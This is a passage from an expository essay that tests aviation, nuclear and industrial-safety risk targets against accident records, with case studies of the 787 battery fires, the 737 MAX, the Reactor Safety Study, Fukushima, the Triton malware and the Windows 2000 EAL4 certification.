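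None of this changes the result, because even the broadest possible count stays within the cautious allowance:

| What counts as a system failure | Fatal accidents, 2016–2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Accidents Boeing attributes to a system or component | 5 |
| The same, plus every loss of control in flight | 11 |
| Every fatal accident in Boeing's count | 31 |
| Every fatal accident in Boeing's count, plus Air India | 32 |
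| Cautious allowance for system failures | 39 |

Boeing's figures cover only larger jets and exclude aircraft built in Russia and China. IATA (2026) includes those aircraft and turboprops, and reported eight fatal accidents in 2025, compared with Boeing's three. IATA's average over the decade was seven fatal accidents per year from all causes. That is still below the 7.8 that the target would allow in 2025 for system failures on only the jets in Boeing's figures.

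The industry has therefore met the overall target comfortably, but the target has also become easier to meet. Even assuming that jets flew only half as many hours a year over the past decade as in 2025, their fatal accident rate was about 8 × 10^-8 per hour, less than a tenth of the one in a million that regulators started from. If system failures now caused as many fatal accidents as the target allows, the total number would more than double, which few passengers would accept.

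### What the totals leave out

Accident totals are much weaker evidence about whether each failure condition meets its limit. Boeing puts the flying time of all commercial jets since 1959 at 1,969 million hours. If a failure condition had been possible on all those flights and had never occurred, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its rate was below about 1.5 × 10^-9 per hour. The history of jet travel is therefore too short to confirm a rate below 10^-9 per hour for one condition, even if we ignore the differences between a 1959 airliner and a current one.

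The totals can also hide a serious breach. Suppose one condition on a new type causes a crash once in ten million hours, a hundred times its limit. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours per year, would have such a crash about once every three years. That would hardly affect the industry's figures, even though a single condition would use up the allowance meant for all of the aircraft's systems.

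Accident totals also omit failures that caused no accident because a backup worked, the pilots coped or the airplane was on the ground. The record of older aircraft provides no direct evidence about a component they didn't carry.

### The Boeing 787 battery

When Boeing proposed lithium-ion batteries for the 787 in 2004, no large airliner had permanently installed, rechargeable ones. In 2006 the FAA noted that these batteries were significantly more prone than older types to internal failures that could make them overheat uncontrollably. Its existing rules did not address the batteries' particular dangers, so it wrote nine special requirements.

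On January 7, 2013, cleaners noticed smoke aboard a 787 parked in Boston, and a mechanic found one of its batteries on fire. Nine days later, a battery failed on another 787 during a flight in Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the Boston fire. According to NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing had predicted that a battery cell would vent, releasing gas or smoke, about once in 10 million flight hours. The 787 fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours when it had two such events:

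2 ÷ 52,000 hours = 3.8 × 10^-5 per hour

This is nearly 400 times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000, so bad luck is a poor explanation. The Japan Transport Safety Board later counted three cases of overheated cells in less than 250,000 hours, a rate still about 120 times the predicted one.

The prediction came from GS Yuasa, which made the batteries. It used statistical methods to estimate a failure rate from about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, none of which had failed. The sample may well have been large enough. A 787 battery has eight cells, so 14,000 cells amount to 1,750 batteries, which would accumulate 30 million hours in about two years. With no failures, that would support an upper limit of 10^-7 failures per hour at 95 percent confidence. But the calculation applies to the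 787 only if an airliner puts the same stresses on the cells as industrial use does, and the NTSB found no documented comparison of the two.

Boeing had also underestimated the severity of an internal short circuit. It classed smoke with fire as catastrophic, with a limit of 10^-9, and smoke alone as hazardous, with a limit of 10^-7. Boeing concluded that only overcharging could start a fire, so it applied the stricter limit to overcharging. It assumed that a short circuit inside a cell would make only that cell vent. The main evidence was a single test in 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a nail through one cell of a charged battery. The cell smoked, but its neighbors did not vent.

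That test used an early version of the battery, below its maximum operating temperature and without the electrical grounding it would have on an airplane. When the NTSB arranged a similar test at the maximum temperature, the overheating spread to every other cell. Japanese investigators ran three tests, and the overheating spread in the two where the battery was grounded. The NTSB's *Boeing 787 Battery Fire* attributes the Boston incident to Boeing's failure to include design requirements against the worst effects of an internal short circuit.

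The battery's classification also affected oversight of its maker, GS Yuasa. The FAA did not treat the battery as a critical component because it was part of a redundant system, and the automated process for choosing suppliers to evaluate never selected GS Yuasa. After the fires, NTSB investigators visited the factory and found that some production steps could leave debris and wrinkles inside cells, and that the factory's scans could not reliably detect these defects.

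The FAA grounded the American 787s until Boeing added insulation between the cells and put each battery in a steel enclosure that vents outside the airplane. With the enclosure, the airplane's safety depends much less on predicting how often a cell will fail.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, it added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor repeatedly activated MCAS. Both airplanes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

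The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing had classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. It did so because it assumed pilots would quickly notice the stabilizer moving, counteract it with the normal controls, and follow the runaway stabilizer checklist if the movement continued.

Boeing tested these assumptions in a flight simulator by moving the stabilizer the way MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor. On the real flights, that sensor also caused the captain's control column to shake, warning of a stall, and triggered alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to diagnose the problem amid several warnings. On the Lion Air flight, the stabilizer pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes.

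The day before that crash, another crew flew the same airplane with the same fault. They switched off the electric controls for the stabilizer and landed safely. The assumptions about pilots therefore had some basis, but the airplane was safe only if every crew worked out what to do in time.

The "major" classification reduced the scrutiny that MCAS received:

- The allowed probability was 10^-5 per hour, 10,000 times higher than for a catastrophic condition.
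- According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, quoted by AirInsight, Boeing did not have to examine the condition with a fault tree or a detailed analysis of failure modes. Only hazardous and catastrophic conditions required these.
- The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe did not rule out Boeing's design, in which one bad sensor could activate MCAS. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) lists this reliance on one sensor among nine contributing factors.

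Boeing had a chance to correct the classification in March 2016, when it revised MCAS to work at lower speeds. Its pilots reassessed the hazards in a simulator and left the classification unchanged.

A limit of 10^-5 per hour would allow ten unintended activations in a million flight hours, so an engineer could have watched the failures happen and concluded that they were rare enough. MCAS was, however, more than 100 times over the limit for a catastrophic condition. Boeing's figures imply that the MAX had made about 7.4 million flights by the end of 2025. At the world fleet's average of 2.4 hours per flight, the two crashes amount to a rate of about 1.1 × 10^-7 per hour. The rate is this high even though most of these flights took place after Boeing had changed the software.

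Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance. The NTSB criticized that guidance for not clearly explaining how to account for several simultaneous alerts. AirlineRatings reported that Indonesian investigators found the assumptions wrong and inconsistent with the "major" class. FAA (2022) later reviewed the whole design and treated the single sensor, the repeated commands and how much control MCAS had over the stabilizer as separate safety issues.

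The MAX shows how a graded scheme can fail at its first step, which is judging how severe a failure could be. Engineers needed a thorough analysis to discover the severity, but the scheme required that analysis only for conditions they had already judged severe.

### Downer's explanation for the safety record

Airliners as a whole are very safe, which is puzzling if engineers can misjudge a new battery by a factor of hundreds. The sociologist John Downer addresses this puzzle in *Rational Accidents*. The tests are impractically long, and Downer points out that a test also always differs from real use in some respects. Engineers have to judge which differences matter, and some reasonable judgments will be wrong in ways that only service reveals. The nail test on the 787 battery, for example, differed from service in ways that turned out to matter.

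Downer concludes that formal assessment can't account for the safety record. On this view, airliners are safe because manufacturers change their designs slowly and the industry investigates its failures thoroughly. Airliners fly so often that even rare faults eventually appear, and the lessons from those faults still apply to the next model as long as it resembles the last. This process depends on a great deal of flying and on past crashes, so Downer doubts that industries with fewer units, such as nuclear power, can copy it.

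Boeing's figures for successive versions of the 737 fit this account, at least until the last one:

| Version | Fatal accidents that destroyed the airplane, per million flights |
| --- | --- |
| 737-100 and -200 | 0.87 |
| 737-300, -400 and -500 | 0.27 |
| 737-600 to -900 | 0.08 |
| 737 MAX | 0.27 |

Each of the first two redesigns had an accident rate about one-third that of the version before it. Pilot training, air traffic control and ground-collision warnings also improved over these decades, so the design changes can't account for the whole decline. The MAX figure is based on only two accidents, both due to the same fault, and it will fall if the airplane continues to fly safely.

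The timing of the improvement also supports Downer. Boeing reports that fatal accident rates fell dramatically in the first decade of jet travel, well before the FAA adopted its numerical scheme in 1982, so numerical limits can't explain that early decline. They could still have contributed to the later decline, including a 60 percent drop in the fatal accident rate between the last two decades.

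However, the MAX does not fit a simple version of the argument well, because it was a modification of a familiar airplane. Boeing developed MCAS as an extension of an existing system and carried over assumptions about pilots from its other models. Years of service with those models may have made the assumptions look safer than they were. Slow change protects passengers only if engineers recognize which parts of the old experience no longer apply.

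### The regulators' and engineers' reply

Airbus instead attributes much of the improvement to new technology. It groups jets into generations, and the fourth generation has computerized flight controls that keep the airplane within safe limits. Over the past ten years, fourth-generation jets had about 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, roughly a third of the rate for the third generation. Computerized controls were a large change, so this is some evidence that a substantial innovation can be introduced safely. But Airbus sells these airplanes, newer jets may also fly for better-equipped airlines, and the figure excludes the Air India crash.

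The FAA can reply that its guidance already puts experience ahead of calculated probabilities. A joint team from the FAA and Boeing defended the 787 on similar grounds in 2014. The team found the airplane's design sound and said both organizations had effective ways to correct problems before and after certification. This partly concedes Downer's point, since relying on corrections after certification means learning from service. The team's assessment was also lenient, given that the fleet needed those corrections within its first 52,000 hours.

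The NTSB's reply is more persuasive because it attributes the battery failure to specific, avoidable weaknesses in the assessment. The draft FAA guidance that Boeing said it was following already told manufacturers to identify and justify their assumptions. Boeing's assessment did not state the assumption that overheating would stay within one cell, or justify applying it to all operating conditions. It was also clear, without a fire, that a battery test should use the final design in its installed condition. The NTSB therefore wanted stricter checks on assumptions, and a panel of independent experts to advise the FAA when manufacturers introduce new technology.

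Downer could answer that investigators easily find the crucial assumption once an accident has exposed it, whereas engineers have to pick it out of thousands beforehand. This objection is fair for the MAX, where Boeing followed the official guidance about pilots. It is weaker for the battery, since batteries had already failed twice during development, with a fire in 2006 and a vented cell in 2009, and investigators suspected an internal short circuit both times.

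Accident statistics can't show how much of airliners' safety is due to formal assessment and how much to lessons from past accidents, because every modern airliner has gone through assessment and benefited from decades of accident investigations. The two explanations do lead to different expectations for a radically new design. If assessment is the main reason airliners are safe, a new design that passes it should be about as safe as its predecessors, whereas Downer's explanation implies that it will be less safe at first, however carefully its makers follow the rules.

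## The core-damage record of nuclear reactors

By January 2026, power reactors had run for 20,551 reactor-years, according to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. That is about 180 million hours, less than a tenth of the time that commercial jets have flown. Three accidents severely damaged five reactor cores during this period. The resulting rate is somewhat above the NRC's core-damage limit of 10^-4 per reactor-year, but three accidents are too few to show that the true rate exceeds it. The accidents do show that reactors so far have been much less safe, on average, than the lowest risk estimates for individual plants imply.

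### Three accidents and five damaged cores

The industry's own summary, World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, lists three significant accidents at nuclear power plants:

- **Three Mile Island, United States, 1979.** About half the core of unit 2 melted, but the plant contained the radiation.
- **Chernobyl, Soviet Ukraine, 1986.** A steam explosion and fire destroyed unit 4. Two people died at first, and radiation poisoning killed 28 more within three months.
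- **Fukushima Daiichi, Japan, 2011.** After a tsunami, units 1, 2 and 3 lost their cooling and their cores largely melted.

According to the IAEA's *International Status and Prospects for Nuclear Power 2025* (2025), 653 power reactors had operated worldwide by the end of 2024. About one in 130 has therefore suffered a severely damaged core.

The rate per reactor-year depends on how one counts Fukushima:

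| | Fukushima as one event | Fukushima as three events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events in 20,551 reactor-years | 3 | 5 |
| Rate per reactor-year | 1.5 × 10^-4 | 2.4 × 10^-4 |
| Reactor-years per event | 6,900 | 4,100 |
| 95% interval for the rate | 3.0 × 10^-5 to 4.3 × 10^-4 | 7.9 × 10^-5 to 5.7 × 10^-4 |

The intervals come from the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant average rate. If the true accident rate were at the lower end of the first interval, we would expect 0.62 accidents in 20,551 reactor-years and have a 2.5 percent chance of seeing three or more. If it were at the upper end, we would expect 8.8 and have a 2.5 percent chance of seeing three or fewer.

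Researchers disagree about whether to count Fukushima once or three times. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) counts it once because a single earthquake and tsunami caused all the damage. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) counts it three times because each of the three reactors also adds its own years to the total operating experience.

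The number of accidents is the right count for estimating how often to expect a nuclear disaster, and the number of damaged cores is the right count for estimating the chance that a particular reactor will melt down. But the interval for five damaged cores is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the three meltdowns at Fukushima were independent. If we use the interval for three accidents and assume that each damages five-thirds of a core on average, the rate per reactor could be from about 5 × 10^-5 to 7 × 10^-4.

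### Comparison with the goals and plant estimates

The NRC's limit of 10^-4 lies inside all of these intervals. At that rate, we would expect about two accidents in the world's operating experience so far, and three or more would be unsurprising. Lower rates fit the record less well:

| Core-damage frequency per reactor-year | Where the figure comes from | Accidents expected in 20,551 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
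| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^-4 | NRC limit, and the international goal for existing reactors | 2.1 | 34% |
| 5 × 10^-5 | US government estimate of 1975 | 1.0 | 9% |
| 10^-5 | International goal for future reactors | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 10^-6 | Industry figure for the best plants now operating | 0.02 | 1 in 700,000 |

The record looks worse if we count damaged cores instead of accidents. If the core-damage rate were 10^-4 per reactor-year, the chance of five or more independent events would be only 6 percent. This overstates the evidence against that rate, however, because the Fukushima meltdowns were not independent.

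Official estimates for particular plants have varied widely. Rose and Sweeting cite American and German studies whose average estimates ranged from 4 × 10^-6 to 3.4 × 10^-4. The observed rate is within that range, so the record is consistent with some plant assessments, but it contradicts the idea that reactors in general have been as safe as the lowest estimates imply.

### Why published counts differ

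There is no official public list of reactor accidents that would establish how many have occurred. Countries report significant events to the IAEA, but Rose and Sweeting found that the agency keeps the reports public for only 12 months, so they used lists from the Guardian newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. Their general-audience article, *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016), argues that public support for nuclear power can't be based on full knowledge while this information is unavailable.

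Rose and Sweeting counted four core melts in 14,766 reactor-years by the end of 2011, or one per 3,700. One of the four was a 1967 accident at a British power reactor. Their 95 percent interval for the rate runs from one per 1,442 reactor-years to one per 13,548. They predicted about three more core melts worldwide in 25 years. Reactors have since run for about 5,800 reactor-years without another severe accident. If the rate were one per 3,700, the chance of a gap that long would be 21 percent, so the prediction could still be right.

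Raju includes smaller accidents in commercial reactors, such as one at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 that melted 50 kilograms of fuel. This gives eight damaged reactors in 15,247 reactor-years, or one per 1,900 reactor-years. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* gives the same rate, based on ten accidents over a longer period, with Fukushima counted as a single accident. *General Conclusions*, a book chapter on nuclear risk, lists 11 meltdowns in 14,400 reactor-years, or one per 1,300.

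Much of this disagreement is about what counts as core damage. The count of three accidents is the hardest to dispute, but it may be too low. The World Nuclear Association describes a partial core melt at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989, caused by badly made valves, but leaves it off its list of significant accidents. Adding Greifswald would raise the rate to one accident per 5,100 reactor-years.

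Another approach is to measure accidents by their cost, which allows many more to be included. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) analyzed 174 accidents since 1946, including some outside power reactors. The rate of accidents that cost at least $20 million had fallen since the 1970s, but Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60 percent of all the damage. Because so much of the damage came from one event, an average over past years does little to predict how bad the next accident could be.

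A later study by the same researchers covered 216 events. Its abstract, on the Rising Powers Initiative website, gives a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, with 388 reactors operating. This works out to one such accident per 34,000 to 84,000 reactor-years. The rate is much lower than Rose and Sweeting's, but the two are compatible because the later study's estimate excludes less costly core melts like Three Mile Island.

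### The objection to pooling old and new designs

Supporters of nuclear power object that a worldwide average combines very different reactor designs. Sauvons le Climat's *Should We Do Without Nuclear Power for Fear of an Accident?* points out that Chernobyl's type of reactor was unstable in some operating conditions, while the types used in France and at Fukushima are stable by design. OECD's *Comparing nuclear accident risks with those from other energy sources* therefore reports core-damage frequencies separately for each generation of reactors. According to the World Nuclear Association, the calculated frequency of large radioactive releases fell by a factor of 1,600 between the earliest reactors, as originally built, and those under construction around 2010. It adds that owners have upgraded older plants.

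This objection is partly right, but leaving out Chernobyl changes the rate less than one might expect. If we drop that accident but keep all the reactor-years, including those of Chernobyl-type reactors, the rate is two accidents in 20,551 reactor-years, or about 10^-4. That is close to the NRC's limit, even though keeping those reactor-years favors the industry.

Some evidence also suggests that reactors have become safer. Raju estimated that the world had accumulated about 5,000 reactor-years by 1989. Two of the three accidents happened before then, and only one has happened in the 15,500 reactor-years since. But even if the accident rate had never changed, there would be a 15 percent chance that at least two of the three would happen in those first 5,000 reactor-years. Rose and Sweeting found a clearer decline in incidents of all sizes, from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010.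 However, a plot of their shorter list showed no improvement after about the first 500 reactor-years.

Raju tried to answer the objection. The French company Areva had estimated a core-damage frequency of 7 × 10^-7 for its new EPR reactor. Raju used Bayesian statistics, counting Fukushima as one event, to calculate a probability of about 3 × 10^-18 that the true rate for reactors was that low. Allowing for steady improvement over time raised the probability only to about 10^-11.

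These tiny probabilities are convincing evidence about the world's reactors as a group, but not about the EPR. Raju's model assumes that reactors have become at most 50 times safer since the early commercial plants, while the industry claims a much larger improvement for new designs. The model therefore rules out part of the industry's claim regardless of the accident record. Raju's stronger point is that the same method of calculation has produced overconfident estimates before, so its results for new reactors deserve suspicion too.

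The industry can't apply this objection only to accidents. If Chernobyl is weak evidence about a new reactor because the designs differ, then so are thousands of safe years at reactors of other designs. The World Nuclear Association nevertheless cites the industry's 20,000 reactor-years as evidence that nuclear power is safe.

### The Reactor Safety Study of 1975

The best way to test a past risk estimate is to compare it with the record of the reactors it covered. In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk of a major accident. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes the project as the first probabilistic risk assessment of its kind. The final report, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975, put the chance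 of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year, or one in 200 per year for the 100 American reactors then expected by 1980.

By the end of 2011, American reactors had run for 3,731 reactor-years, with one core melt in a commercial power plant, at Three Mile Island. At the study's estimated rate, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 17 percent, so the accident didn't prove the estimate wrong.

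The study's stated uncertainty was a bigger problem. The study claimed to be accurate to within a factor of five, which put the core-melt rate between once in 4,000 and once in 100,000 reactor-years. After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

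One reason was how the study handled common-cause failures. To calculate the chance that three neighboring control rods would all fail to enter the core, it took a single rod's failure probability, about 10^-4, and made two assumptions:

- If the rods fail independently, the probability is (10^-4)^3 = 10^-12.
- If 1 percent of single failures disable all three rods, it is 0.01 × 10^-4 = 10^-6.

These answers differ by a factor of a million. The study took the square root of their product, which gave 10^-9. An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10^-7, 500 times higher, and nothing in the data favored either method. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They would have preferred a range to a single number.

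The study also examined only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others. One of the two had an automatic pump shutoff that cut the calculated chance of a core melt from one type of accident by a factor of ten, but many other reactors lacked it. Lewis and colleagues were unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the study concluded.

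Some of the study's errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. For example, the study did not account for operators improvising in an emergency, as they did during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, an industry response by Science Applications, Inc., argued that the core-melt estimate was probably 12 times too high, but agreed that the error bars were much too narrow. If the true rate had been 12 times lower than the study's estimate, American reactors would have had only a 1.5 percent chance of a core melt by 2011. The accident record therefore supports the original estimate more than it supports this correction.

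In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) announced that it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. The Commission had earlier publicized a one in five billion chance per year that a reactor accident would kill someone living near a plant. The Three Mile Island accident happened about two months after the announcement.

### One tsunami and thirteen generators

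The nuclear industry had an old habit of multiplying failure probabilities as if failures were independent. Raju cites a 1966 assessment in which General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year. The company reasoned that three major subsystems would have to fail together and that each would fail once in a hundred years.

Fukushima Daiichi had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami disabled all but one. Raju shows how badly the independence assumption fails in such a case. If each generator had a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing would be:

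13 × 0.1^12 × 0.9 ≈ 10^-11

The important number was how often a wave could reach the generators. Suppose, as an invented example, that a large enough wave strikes a site once in 1,000 years and floods every generator. Flooding then causes power loss at a frequency of 10^-3 per year, whether the plant has two generators or 20. Moving some generators to higher ground or making them watertight could remove most of that risk.

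The frequency of the wave is also hard to estimate, because very large earthquakes and tsunamis are rare. Raju considers this uncertainty large enough to outweigh the apparent precision of the rest of the calculation. Similar uncertainty affects estimates for new reactors. Westinghouse concluded that floods, extreme winds and earthquakes added little to the risk of core damage at its AP1000 reactor. That may be true, but confirming it requires knowing how often such events will exceed the design limits at each site.

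Fukushima also exposed a problem with core-damage frequency, which is calculated for one reactor at a time. Three neighboring reactors could each meet a limit of 10^-4 even if every accident that damaged one would damage all three. The people nearby would then face larger disasters than one would expect from the individual figures.

The World Nuclear Association says that some recent designs, which can cool the core without electrical power, would have prevented the Fukushima accident. Such cooling is a good answer to the loss of power there because it doesn't need the generators, but it doesn't help with a shared cause of failure that designers haven't thought of. Lewis and colleagues warned in 1978 that no fault tree or event tree can be complete.

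### Weak points, repairs and near misses

Lewis and colleagues still considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more widely. The Reactor Safety Study had found that the largest contributor to core-melt risk in one type of reactor was a problem with check valves, which are meant to let water flow in only one direction. Operators of the affected reactors had dealt with the problem by the time of the review.

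The study also found that small leaks, operating disturbances and human error contributed substantially to the risk. Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this. Six months later, all three played a part at Three Mile Island. After a disturbance there, a valve stuck open and leaked coolant, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The study had identified the right kind of accident, even though the overall probability was uncertain.

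Risk assessment is usually better at comparing repairs than at predicting the total number of accidents. If an analyst estimates that the power grid fails three times as often as it really does, the estimated benefits of a better generator and a larger battery will both be three times too high, but their ranking will stay the same. The NRC's 1979 instructions followed this logic. Staff could use the study to compare designs or requirements, as long as they took the criticisms into account, but could not make its probabilities the main basis for a decision.

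Rankings can still be wrong when an error affects one option more than another. For example, an assessment that leaves out tsunamis will show no benefit from a sea wall, even if its figures for pumps and valves are accurate.

Near misses can improve core-damage figures even when no meltdown occurs. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains that analysts can use a risk assessment to judge how serious an actual event was, such as the discovery of a broken emergency pump. They treat the failures that happened as certain and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed.

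The invented plant used earlier to explain probabilistic risk assessment has two diesel generators. In one possible near miss, it loses grid power and one generator fails to start, but the other works. Allowing for shared causes, the second generator had about a 6 percent chance of failing too, and the operators would then have failed to restore power one time in ten. The near miss therefore had a probability of about 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.006 of becoming a core-damage accident. Ten such events in 1,000 reactor-years would imply a core-damage frequency of 6 × 10^-5 per reactor-year from this cause alone.

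Lewis and colleagues describe a case in which a fault found before it caused harm changed an estimate. A test at a German reactor of American design revealed that the emergency shutdown system did not work. NRC staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years of experience. With monthly tests, such a fault would stay hidden for about two weeks on average, so the system would be unavailable in about 6 out of 100,000 emergencies, four to five times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate.

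*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) argues that three to five core-damage events are too few for sound statistics unless researchers also study smaller incidents. But analysts who study near misses still need a model to estimate what would have happened next. They can use near misses to correct their estimate of a generator's failure rate, but can learn little from them about a flood that has never come close to the plant.

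### What five damaged cores can establish

The record is strong evidence that past reactors as a group did not have a core-damage frequency as low as 10^-5. It can't establish whether they met the 10^-4 limit. A single new accident would raise the observed accident rate by a third, and a long period without one would lower it only slowly. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that the average rate was below 10^-4, we would need about 78,000 reactor-years of experience with no accidents beyond the three so far. The 415 reactors now operating would take another 137 years to reach that total, and by then different designs would have replaced most of them.

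The operating record is even less informative about the newest reactors. Confirming Areva's figure for the EPR from operation alone would take about 4.2 million reactor-years without core damage, or 10,000 years for a fleet as large as today's. Regulators must therefore rely on calculation for any claim that new reactors are hundreds of times safer than old ones. Frank von Hippel, a member of Lewis's group, doubted that risk assessment could give high confidence in a core-melt probability well below the limit set by experience. The new designs may well be that safe, but neither their short operating history nor the past performance of risk assessment is enough to show it.

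## Certified controllers and security products in service

Researchers can compare accidents with hours flown or years of reactor operation, but nobody seems to keep similar totals of time in use for industrial safety controllers or certified security products. The evidence on SILs and EALs comes mostly from incident investigations, government reviews and flaws found by outside researchers, so it is more useful for understanding how certified equipment fails than for estimating how often it does.

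### Where control systems go wrong

HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, analyzes incidents in which industrial control systems failed. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports the primary causes of 34 of them, by stage of work:

| Stage at which the primary cause arose | Share of incidents |
| --- | --- |
| Specification | 44% |
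| Changes after the system entered service | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and final checks | 6% |

A specification describes what the system has to do. If the specification for a chemical reactor's shutdown system covers overheating but not excess pressure, reliable parts and flawless code won't make it shut down the reactor when the pressure gets too high. A SIL calculation assumes the specification is correct, so it would not reveal errors in the specification, the most common cause in the table.

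The sample has only 34 incidents, which HSE published to raise awareness. Even if they were a random sample, the true share due to specification could be anywhere from roughly 30 to 60 percent. The analysis also dates from the guide's first edition in 1995, before IEC 61508 existed, so it describes the problem the standard was meant to solve, not how well SIL-rated systems have performed since. HSE maintains that the findings still apply despite advances in technology, which is plausible because people still write the specifications.

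SOE's *Safety first*, a trade article on HSE's analysis of 100 serious incidents, concludes that IEC 61508 "is not enough". In one incident, a maintenance engineer climbed into a machine that seemed to have stopped but was only pausing in its automatic cycle. In another, an engineer entered through a gate with an interlock, a device that should have kept the machine off. The interlock had failed, and the machine restarted. The article adds that companies don't always periodically check interlocks and emergency stops.

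Skipped checks can cancel much of the benefit of a high SIL. The invented reactor shutdown used earlier to explain SILs has a failure probability of about 0.0014 per demand if technicians test it every three months. If they don't test it for five years, the average over that period is:

1.25 × 10^-6 × 43,800 hours ÷ 2 = 0.027

This is 20 times higher. The shutdown would drop from SIL 2 to SIL 1, although nobody had changed the equipment.

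To test the levels themselves, researchers would need to know how often SIL 1, SIL 2 and SIL 3 functions failed when plants needed them. A collection of incidents can't provide these failure rates, because it omits the occasions when the functions worked.

### The Triton attack

In 2017, malware called Triton reached a Triconex safety controller at a plant in the Middle East, and the controller responded by shutting the plant down. Schneider Electric makes Triconex controllers, which are certified for functions up to SIL 3. According to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, Triton was the first malware to target a safety system directly.

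A SIL calculation treats dangerous failures as random events that have nothing to do with whether the plant needs protection at that moment. An intruder can make the two happen together. In the reactor example, the company tolerates one fatal accident in 100,000 years. Suppose that once in 1,000 years an intruder disables both the alarm and the shutdown, then makes the reactor overheat. If someone is close enough to die a quarter of the time, attacks alone cause fatal accidents at a rate of:

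0.001 per year × 0.25 = 2.5 × 10^-4 per year

That is 25 times the tolerated rate, and more reliable hardware would not reduce it. The figure of one attack in 1,000 years is also invented, and a real company would have little basis for choosing such a figure.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to clean any laptop that had been on another network before connecting it to the safety network, to display an alarm whenever the controller's key was in the programming position, and to remove and secure the key. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 calls for engineers to analyze security threats if an attack is reasonably foreseeable, but a SIL does not measure how well they do so.

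The shutdown is some evidence that designing equipment to fail safely also helps against attackers, but the evidence is weak because an intruder who understood the controller better might have avoided triggering the shutdown. Reusing Triton at another plant would have taken much more work, since each plant configures its safety system differently.

### The Windows 2000 certificate

In October 2002, Windows 2000 became the first Microsoft product to receive a Common Criteria certificate, at EAL4. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002) reports that the process cost millions of dollars and took three years of effort.

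Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that the result meant very little. The evaluators used a set of requirements, called a protection profile, that assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and only casual or accidental attempts to break in. In Shapiro's reading, a customer who wanted to stay within those assumptions should not connect the computer to the internet, use email or install software from anyone who wasn't completely trustworthy, but few people used Windows that way.

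Shapiro also criticized EAL4 itself, comparing it to an audit in which the accountant checks that all the paperwork is there but never checks the numbers. On his account, evaluators inspected essentially none of the code. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, showed this was wrong. The evaluators' manual required them to examine a sample of the code and to keep sampling if they found cause for concern. Jarvis also noted that they tested the security functions themselves and visited the developer's site.

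Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, had earlier taken a more favorable view of EAL4. Shapiro called the gap between EAL3 and EAL4 "significant and meaningful" because EAL3 basically required a systematic quality process, while at EAL4 the evaluators examined whether the design addressed the requirements.

Shapiro's objection to the profile holds despite Jarvis's corrections. Jarvis agreed that the profile's requirements were not enough for a computer on the internet, and traced them to a 1985 US Defense Department standard. Microsoft had few better options. As Shapiro conceded, no more complete profile for operating systems existed, and commercial versions of Unix did no better.

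The evaluation also covered only specific versions of Windows 2000. Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* lists three editions, each with Service Pack 3 and one additional fix. A customer who installed a later service pack was using software that the evaluators had not examined.

### Two reviews of the US scheme

The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the National Security Agency now manages, runs Common Criteria evaluations in the United States. Since July 2002, federal policy has generally required national security systems to use evaluated products. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, reviewed the scheme in 2006 and found that nobody had measured whether it worked.

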